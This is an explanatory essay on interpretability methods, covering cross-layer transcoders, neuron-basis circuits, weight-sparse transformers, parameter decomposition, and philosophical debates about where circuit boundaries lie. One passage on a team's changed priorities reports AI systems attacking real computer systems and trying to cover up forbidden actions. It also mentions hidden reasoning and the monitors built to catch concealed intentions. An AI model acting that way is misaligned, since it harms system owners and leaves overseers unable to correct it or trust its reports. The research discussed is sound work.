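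If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. When both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1; otherwise i is 0. The network takes two steps, and ablating the second-layer neuron removes the answer.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features, using eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them respond to the four inputs for which the answer is true and write that answer directly to the second layer's output. The per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later layers' outputs, recovered the real second step. Because the cross-layer transcoder leaves no reconstruction error, its error nodes would be empty and both graph scores would be perfect, so neither score can detect this kind of failure.

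The training objective favours the shortcut. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds no penalty. Others also penalise the length of a feature's output vectors, but they concatenate the vectors for all layers before measuring the length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then gets a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors would get a total penalty of 4.

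If real transcoders benefit from this discount, early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features and influence. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

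These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the cross-layer graph of the licence is wrong. The model may really look the phrase up, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoder could have invented the intermediate step. The hand-built network also has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table for it is unusually small. One proposed remedy is to penalise the vector for each layer separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers, so the discount may not be the whole cause.

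A more direct test is to block what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if several layers were only strengthening the same feature, and fail if a later layer was transforming an intermediate result.

Per-layer transcoders can also diverge from the mechanism they imitate. An example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the absolute value function, which two neurons compute exactly for each number:

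|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This activates three neurons for the vector (1, −1, 1), one for each number. If that vector turns up very often in the training data, a transcoder can save two activations by giving it a feature of its own that outputs (1, 1, 1). The output is right, but the network contains no detector for that vector, so a preference for few active parts can add parts to the explanation that the network doesn't have.

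### Ordinary neurons again

Neurons are already part of the network, so a circuit made of them needs no replacement model or error nodes. The usual objection is that such circuits are too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* attributes much of that reputation to where researchers measured the neurons in earlier comparisons and how they scored them.

An MLP block expands its input into many neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then compresses the result into an output vector. Earlier work had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the output vector. These coordinates are close to arbitrary, because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately, as it does on the neurons. Using the neurons instead of the output coordinates made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality.

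The test task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. The researchers used mean ablation and scored faithfulness with the same adjusted ratio as *MIB*. Their completeness score puts the remainder, C̄, in place of the circuit:

completeness = [F(C̄) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE ones. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, and the gap closed. The SAE circuits had been allowed to include error nodes, so the neurons matched them without that help.

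This is good evidence that a short list of neurons can control this behaviour. But it covers less of the network than one might infer from the scores, because the candidate nodes were all MLP neurons and the attention layers kept running. Information about the subject has to reach the verb's position through attention, so the circuit leaves out an essential part of the mechanism, which was never tested. The completeness score also measures only the effect of ablating the whole circuit, not parts of it. Subject-verb agreement may also be an easy case, since Li and Subramani found that ablating a neuron-level IOI circuit left accuracy unchanged.

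The researchers also repeated a case study that others had done with cross-layer transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Interest in neurons has grown during 2026. *I Can See Everything*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. The post describes the work as important but cautions against comparing this figure directly with much lower ones from earlier studies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone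 and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If most neurons do have one main function, a boundary between neurons splits fewer concepts than the superposition hypothesis implies. The boundary may still be unstable, because a behaviour can depend slightly on thousands of neurons that are each easy to interpret, and the researcher has to decide how many of them to include.

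### Networks with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* changes the network itself. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many computations, which should keep the circuits for different behaviours separate.

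The tests covered 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a trained mask removed as many nodes as possible, by fixing them at their average values over the training data, while keeping the loss at 0.15. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not do the tasks by itself.

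The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A reader can therefore inspect everything that crosses the boundary, which is not feasible for a head in GPT-2.

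A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two, led to a prediction about new inputs. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. In 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger support for the circuit than a faithfulness score, because nobody had used the error to find the circuit.

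Much of what these circuits leave out is capability that the sparse models have lost. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. To explain existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of a single quotation mark. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect, and any computation the bridges fail to translate stays unexplained.

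Even in the sparse models, the circuits do not satisfy causal scrubbing. Swapping values that the explanation treats as equivalent preserved performance on only some tasks. In early experiments, resampling the excluded nodes was a much harder test than mean ablation. The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit far more often than help it.

That defence is weaker when a program searches for the exceptions. A trained mask tries many combinations of nodes and keeps those that work, including any that work only because of the ablation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found signs of this in a replication on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but many of the circuits misdescribed the model:

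- On a nonsense task, where the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- In the "he" or "she" circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly instead. The circuit worked because the nodes it kept were nearly silent on all the other words.
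- One node became a detector of questions after pruning, although its activity in the original model did not distinguish questions from statements.

A pruned circuit can therefore fail on new prompts, as happened in a simplified IOI task. The model reads a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and should continue with "her", the pronoun for the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. That rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

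The replication replaced excluded nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but its author suspects that mean values would have been more faithful. The results therefore count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as the author also concludes. They are also a reason not to treat a circuit's small size as evidence that it is correct. The model's final normalisation step, whose rescaling also accounts for some self-repair, caused part of the problem. Fixing the normalisation factor at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved their predictions for same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

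### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition searches a network's weights for parts, and tests the excluded parts during the search. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues made it more scalable later that year by ablating inactive parts by random amounts during training. Both studies mainly used toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and replaced some of the random ablations with adversarial ones.

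The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures the input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. The subcomponents and a remainder matrix, Δ, add up to the original weights, so the method doesn't need a replacement network of a different design.

A second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at each position in the text. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m:

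1. If g = 1, m must also be 1, so the subcomponent stays as it is.
2. If g = 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. In between, m can be anything from g to 1.

The output should stay close to the original for all permitted choices of m. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original output, plus penalties on the number of important subcomponents, how often each is important, and the size of Δ.

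This is a stricter requirement than faithfulness, which is tested with the whole remainder switched off. Suppose group A and group B each add 3 to the logit difference and group N subtracts 4, as in the invented network that could explain the two IOI circuits. Group A alone gives 3 and passes the faithfulness test. But a test that can also restore part of the remainder can bring back N without B, which makes the logit difference 3 − 4 = −1, so it correctly rejects the description "A does this task".

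The requirement also rules out useless decompositions that amount to a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for each prompt in a dataset. Each component would produce the right output for its prompt alone and be labeled the only important one for that prompt. Every prompt would then have a perfectly faithful circuit with one component. The decomposition fails the requirement because restoring the components for other prompts would ruin the output. When a decomposition passes, the important components for two prompts can be combined, and the combination should still work on both.

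Nobody can try every choice of m, and random choices are a weak substitute because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 50 excluded subcomponents each add 0.1 to the logit difference and another 50 each subtract 0.1. If every m is a random number between 0 and 1, the total typically shifts by about 0.3. An adversarial choice that keeps the first 50 and deletes the others shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most harmful choices of m by gradient ascent. In their evaluation, they use the same ablation setting for each subcomponent across a whole batch of text, which makes it harder for the search to exploit the quirks of a single sentence.

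They split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each position. The next table gives the loss on new text and the share of its training computation that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What is running | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
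| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing Δ alone has little effect on the loss, so the unexplained weights account for little of the model's behaviour. Removing the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss more, from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. The last two rows show that a cutoff is still necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with a scale that runs from short, rough descriptions to long, accurate ones.

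Adversarial ablation reveals a larger remainder. The more steps the search takes, the more damage it finds:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean a probability of 44% for that token, and 3.84 would mean 2%. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely degrades the output.

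Whether this refutes the decomposition depends on how much robustness we should demand. In the example with 100 small effects, an adversary can always do damage, yet a description that omits all 100 predicts the normal output almost perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that requiring complete robustness would exclude some good descriptions, so they propose requiring robustness only to ablations that someone would realistically perform. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary depend on the intended use. They also don't claim that their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

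The method has clearer advantages as a source of units. Its subcomponents in attention layers usually span several heads, including the subcomponents that make the model attend to the previous token. This suggests that treating heads as units divides some mechanisms in the wrong place. The method is also less prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so that the number of parts depends on the dictionary's size. With each method's usual training, it reproduced the model's output with fewer active parts than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the methods matching objectives.

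To check what a subcomponent involved in emoticons does, Bushnaq and colleagues edited it so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but they had picked a favourable case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They also made graphs of how subcomponents influence one another on particular prompts. They acknowledge that these graphs are incomplete explanations, because one can't calculate the output from a graph without running the original model.

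### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed cross-layer transcoders, no longer makes complete explanation its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) writes that the team used to aim to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

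One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. The team already bases monitors on these tools, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. The other reason is urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

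Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against this change, on the grounds that the field is still finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, with the weight-sparse models as a recent example, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

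The change of priorities is a judgement about where effort will produce results soonest, and no experiment has shown that complete explanations are impossible. The change makes the boundary less important for some purposes. A monitor that detects concealed intentions can be useful without a list of every component behind them, provided that it works on new cases. But if investigators conclude that one internal signal drove a model's decision to attack a system, they are also claiming that the signals they left out did not drive it, and they need to test that claim on the original model.

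## Is the boundary a fact about the network or a choice of the explainer?

Learned features, sparse weights and weight decompositions give researchers different parts to build circuits from, but researchers still have to decide which parts to include. The resulting boundary could be called arbitrary in several senses, and only some of them threaten the claim that a circuit explains what a network does.

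### Three senses of "arbitrary"

A boundary can be relative to a question. London has one population within its administrative border and a larger one if commuter towns count, and both figures are correct. A boundary can also be underdetermined, meaning the available evidence fits several answers. Nobody knows exactly how many people lived within London's walls in 1300, although there was a definite number. Or a boundary can be indeterminate, meaning there is no right answer. No exact height separates hills from mountains, and better surveying would not reveal one.

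Circuits provide examples of all three:

| Sense | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to a question | In the compiled model X-Proportion, the edge that carries character positions belongs to the circuit only if working out the positions is part of the task | Stating the question |
| Underdetermined | When both inputs to an OR gate carry the same signal, a circuit with either one gives the right outputs | An intervention for which the candidates make different predictions |
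| Indeterminate | The IOI backup group contains heads with an effect above 2%, but nothing in GPT-2 small makes 2% special | Nothing, although one can report every head's effect without a cutoff |

The two IOI circuits that share only 4% of their edges show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the circuit. Accuracy is only one kind of evidence, though, so one circuit may still be better than another.

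### Natural joints

If networks had natural divisions, researchers could discover boundaries instead of choosing them. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes one form such divisions could take, in nearly decomposable systems, where parts interact strongly within their own group and weakly with parts of other groups.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table gives invented numbers for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry is the number of degrees per hour a cubicle warms for every degree by which the other cubicle is hotter.

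| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

A temperature difference between the two cubicles of a room shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.02t). After three hours, less than 1% of the difference between cubicles is left, but 94% of the difference between rooms. The difference between rooms takes about ten days to fall below 1% of its initial value. Over a few hours, one can describe each room almost as if the other did not exist. Over several days, the rooms affect each other, but only through their averages, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how they interact.

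The division into rooms still depends on a cutoff, which Simon calls ε, for how weak the links between groups must be. Any cutoff from 0.01 to just under 1 gives the same two rooms. If heat passed through the thick walls at a rate of 0.8, only cutoffs between 0.8 and 1 would give those rooms, and they would hardly behave as separate units. The researcher chooses the cutoff in both cases, but the building determines how wide a range of cutoffs gives the same division.

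Whether a network has such gaps is therefore an empirical question. The residual stream makes links easy to form, since every head can read what all earlier layers wrote. In GPT-2 small, circuits change when the threshold or data changes slightly, which suggests that many edges lie close to the usual cutoffs. The quotation-mark circuit in the weight-sparse model looks more like one of Simon's rooms, because its main components have few connections to the rest of the network.

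Even a clean gap between strong and weak interactions would not fully answer the question, because components can interact strongly without being relevant to the behaviour being explained. Two heads may exchange strong signals about a sentence's grammar while adding nothing to the choice between "Mary" and "John". Near decomposability divides a system into modules, whereas a circuit is supposed to contain what matters for one behaviour.

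There is also less reason to expect near decomposability in networks than in organisms. Simon argued that complex things evolve much faster from stable intermediate forms. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of interruption whenever they add a part. An interruption destroys the unfinished assembly. The watchmaker who works without stable subassemblies takes about 4,000 times as long as the one who uses subassemblies of about ten parts. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together instead of building a network piece by piece, and ordinary training does little to discourage weak links between modules.

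Simon also asked whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand the parts that are not. The same bias could affect circuit research, since a behaviour with a tidy circuit is easier to publish than one spread over thousands of components.

### What belongs to a mechanism?

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with cells and brains. Visible borders such as membranes are of limited help. For example, the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre and excludes much of what is inside it.

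In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. If neither is possible, the part does not belong. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which rises when people perform mental tasks. Preventing the rise would not stop people from performing the tasks, so blood flow is not part of the mechanism, even though it is a reliable sign of activity. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads seem to pass both halves of the test, because replacing their output can reverse the model's choice of name and changing the prompt changes their output.

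The half of the test that intervenes on the behaviour has a logical problem. Craver borrowed a standard account of causal experiments, in which changing X shows that X affects Y only if the experimenter does not also change Y by another route. But a behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change it without changing what some of them do. In the same way, a team's total score can't rise unless some player's score rises. The total doesn't cause that player's score to rise, because the player's score is part of the total.

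In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answered this objection by redescribing the experiments. They treat a behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, so that an experimenter intervenes on the input and not on the whole. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a particular neuron belongs to the mechanism, it is enough to establish four things:

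1. Silencing the neuron during a touch prevents or alters the retreat.
2. Stimulating the neuron directly makes the worm retreat.
3. When a touch makes the worm retreat, the neuron is active.
4. The activity in these experiments is of the same kind, and its strengths overlap.

Together, these results are meant to show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat, which is what Craver and colleagues think it means to be part of a mechanism. The matching condition prevents effects that occur at different levels of activity from being treated as a single process. For example, a light touch makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but no light touch could kill it. The same condition would exclude the extreme values in the XOR experiments.

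Craver and colleagues accept that some genuine parts fail the test. Removing one kidney barely changes the regulation of the blood, because the other compensates, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. A bicycle can't move without its bottom bracket, which holds the axle of the pedals, but the bracket fails the test because turning the pedals doesn't change it and stimulating it can't drive the bicycle. Its counterpart in a network is a component that writes the same constant on every prompt.

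Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test can't draw a boundary, because it can show that a part is inside but not that a part is outside. They also doubt that the bracket lies causally between the pedals and the movement, since pedalling has no effect on it. If the bracket counts merely because the movement depends on it, then gravity and a moderate temperature count too. A neural network has an obvious outer limit that excludes gravity, but thousands of constant bias terms would still count.

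Baumgartner and Casini also show that a part can pass all four checks without carrying the signal. Their example is abstract, but a language model could contain something similar. For instance, a head might respond to the repeated name only in questions, while later layers use the head's output only in statements. In statements, the answer depends on the head's default activity, so ablating or stimulating the head changes the answer. In questions, the head responds to the name, but the model answers correctly by another route. A researcher who pools these results would conclude that the head carries information about the name to the answer, though it never does. They recommend blocking the other route, keeping the background conditions the same, and checking whether the input can still affect the output.

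Their objections limit what these experiments can establish, but they don't make circuit membership arbitrary. Whether a signal passes through a head on a given prompt is a fact about the network, and a careful experiment can reveal it. The researcher's choice is mainly whether to list constants, redundant parts and very small contributors.

### Does the phenomenon fix the boundary?

Many philosophers who write about mechanisms hold that the choice of phenomenon fixes the boundary. A biologist can choose to ask how the heart pumps blood or how it makes a sound, but which parts contribute to each is a matter of fact. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues more cautiously that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins always involves some convention.

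*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that the choice of function also affects how the parts fit together. It seems natural to divide a grandfather clock into gears, weights and a cabinet. But if someone used the clock as a doorstop, its weight distribution would matter and the gears would be irrelevant.

The paper's main example comes from neuroscience. When one neuron signals another across a synapse, the two are at the same level of the mechanism. Neurons can also influence each other through electric fields, which groups of neurons produce together. One of the same two neurons may help make up the field, while the other interacts with the field as a whole. The first neuron is then a component of something that acts on the second, so the two are at different levels. The paper concludes that if functions depend on the investigator's perspective, so do the levels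 of a mechanism. It does not extend this conclusion to the neurons themselves or their interactions, which are the same in both descriptions.

Specifying the phenomenon removes some of the researcher's freedom in drawing a circuit's boundary, but not all of it. "GPT-2 small prefers Mary to John" and "GPT-2 small assigns these probabilities to every token" are different phenomena, and ACDC found different circuits when its objective changed from one to the other. Once the researcher has chosen a phenomenon, prompts and replacement values, each head has a definite effect. But the phenomenon doesn't determine how large that effect must be for the head to belong to the circuit, so the boundary can remain indeterminate.

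Evidence may also fail to identify what a part does, even when researchers agree on the phenomenon. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) describes experiments on the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. Researchers labelled the cells that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in another. The mice later froze when they were back in the first place, though they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells store the memory of that place. According to Mace, at least six functions fit the result, and some are incompatible with each other. For example, the cells might hold the memory itself, or they might hold only an index to a memory stored in the cortex.

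Part of the difficulty, according to Mace, is that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part. Interpretability researchers can do this exactly and as often as they like. So when several accounts of a network fit the evidence, it is worth looking for an intervention that distinguishes between them before concluding that no account is right.

### Several true descriptions, or any description?

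Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a general definition of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher first assigns each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, with a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i),

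where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also allow for approximate abstraction, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree, and they treat circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as special cases.

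A network can have more than one correct abstraction. In an invented network with inputs x, y and z, one hidden neuron computes x + y, another copies z, and the output adds the two. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the first neuron's value with 9, its value on (4, 5, 7). The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

| Proposed algorithm | What the first neuron holds after the swap | Predicted output | Correct? |
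|---|---|---|---|
| Add x and y, then add z | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Yes |
| Track only whether each number is odd or even | Odd | Odd + odd = even | Yes |
| Add y and z, then add x | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 | No |

The description "returns the sum of its inputs" is also true, but it can't be used to predict the result of the swap. A researcher can thus choose how much detail to include, as long as the description is true. The choice is arbitrary only in that it depends on the question being asked, which does not make the explanation less faithful.

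Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the definition becomes trivial to satisfy if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The IOI task shows how this can happen when some layer of a network has a different activation for every prompt, as is likely in practice. Two of the possible rules for the task are "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause".

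1. A complicated enough function can identify the prompt from the activation.
2. The function can then work out the value of any variable in either rule, such as which name occurs twice, even if the network never computes it.
3. When the researcher swaps that variable, the function can supply a new activation that makes the later layers give whatever answer the rule predicts. Such an activation exists as long as the later layers can give that answer at all.

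Both rules would pass, and so would any other rule that gives the right outputs, because the translation performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Limiting the translation to simple functions removes some ambiguity, but not all. Suppose the hidden layer of the adding network copies x, y and z, and the output adds all three. The researcher can describe the layer by x + y, y and z, a simple linear change of coordinates. Raising x + y while holding y and z fixed means raising x, so the output rises by the same amount, as it would if the network added x and y first. A similar choice of coordinates supports "add y and z first", so both algorithms pass even though the layer computes neither sum.

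A circuit made of heads uses a much stricter translation, because each step has to take place in particular heads. The triviality proof therefore shows that "the network implements this algorithm" is an incomplete claim until the researcher says which translations are allowed, but it doesn't show that every circuit is equally faithful. The researcher's choice of which translations to allow reflects a view about what it means for a network to compute something, and the outputs alone can't justify that choice.

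### Is there something for an explanation to match?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined because a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the "ur-explanation", the idealised account of how the network's learned internal structure produces its outputs on a given range of inputs. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account.

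Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers' aims and assumptions influence which explanation is best. Someone who needs a safety guarantee wants more precision than someone making a crude change to a model's behaviour. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes from the start that features are sparse and linear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is also a choice.

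Their definition still needs a rule for omissions. Suppose one explanation predicts the activations of three heads perfectly and leaves out 23 others, while a second predicts all 26 with an average error of 10%. If only the stated predictions count, the first has no error and is more faithful. If each omission counts as an error of 100%, the first has an average error of 23/26, or 88%, and the second is far more faithful. Comparing an explanation with the network's activations doesn't show which rule to use, and drawing a circuit boundary requires this choice.

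Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. The network's complete computation is certainly unique, but a shorter account of it need not be. Hadad and colleagues analysed a logical network with five different circuits, each of which is perfectly faithful but would not be if any part were removed. It is more plausible that faithfulness is well defined once the researcher has fixed the inputs, the precision, the measure and the treatment of omissions, so that how faithful an explanation is no longer depends on who judges it.

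### Systems and environments

The paper on the XOR experiments compares a circuit's boundary to the line between a system and its environment, citing Chvykov's work on dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. In that framework, physics doesn't determine where the system ends, and different divisions of the same whole produce different patterns.

To see what the analogy supports, suppose x changes at a rate of y per second and y changes at a rate of −x per second, starting from x = 0 and y = 1.

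| What counts as the system | What happens to y | What x does |
|---|---|---|
| Both x and y | It changes freely | Swings between −1 and 1 for ever |
| Only x | An experimenter holds it at its starting value, 1 | Rises by 1 every second without limit |
| Only x | An experimenter holds it at its long-run average, 0 | Stays at 0 |

The last two rows closely resemble ablation, where the result also depends on the boundary and the replacement value.

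But the analogy doesn't show that the truth about the intact system depends on the boundary. When nobody interferes, x swings back and forth, whether or not anyone calls y part of the environment. Saying that x follows y, which comes from outside, is faithful but partial. An experiment with the same boundary seems to support the claim that x rises steadily by itself, but that claim is false, because the experiment shows only how x behaves in isolation and not how it behaves in the whole system.

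Circuits are also easier to separate from their surroundings than x is from y. In the example, x and y continually affect each other, but within a single forward pass of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A researcher can therefore record every signal that enters a circuit from the rest of the network and check whether the explanation accounts for it.

### From a chosen boundary to an unfaithful explanation

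Researchers choose a circuit's boundary, but the circuit can still be a faithful explanation of the network, because a question that someone has chosen can have a true answer. Suppose that mean-ablating five heads, one at a time, lowers the logit difference by 2.0, 1.2, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45. A researcher could ask which heads have an effect of at least 0.5, and the answer would be the first three, or which have an effect of at least 0.4, and the answer would be all five. Both answers are true of the network.

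The sceptic's conclusion becomes reasonable when researchers don't state their choice of cutoff. "The mechanism consists of these three heads" implies that the other two make no difference, which is false. A second team using the lower cutoff would list five heads, and the two papers would seem to disagree about the network when they differ only in their cutoffs.

It is also reasonable when small changes to the choice change the conclusion. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.47 adds a fourth head. If that head copies the right name, as the first three do, the list changes but the explanation hardly does. If it copies the most recent name, the model is using a second strategy that the original explanation omitted. So a small change to the cutoff may change the list of parts, but it shouldn't change the account of how the network works. The choice of cutoff would hardly matter if the last two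 effects were 0.05 and 0.04 instead, because any cutoff from just above 0.05 to 0.52 would give the same three heads.

Stating every choice is not enough, however. Describing a circuit as "the edges this program returned with these settings" is accurate but explains nothing about the network. A researcher could also try many cutoffs and present the one with the best result as if it had been chosen in advance. Stability across prompts is limited evidence too, since component-level circuits recur partly because they contain the same MLP blocks whatever the task. An explanation that survives small changes to its boundary may still be wrong, and testing it requires predictions about interventions or prompts that were not used to choose the boundary.
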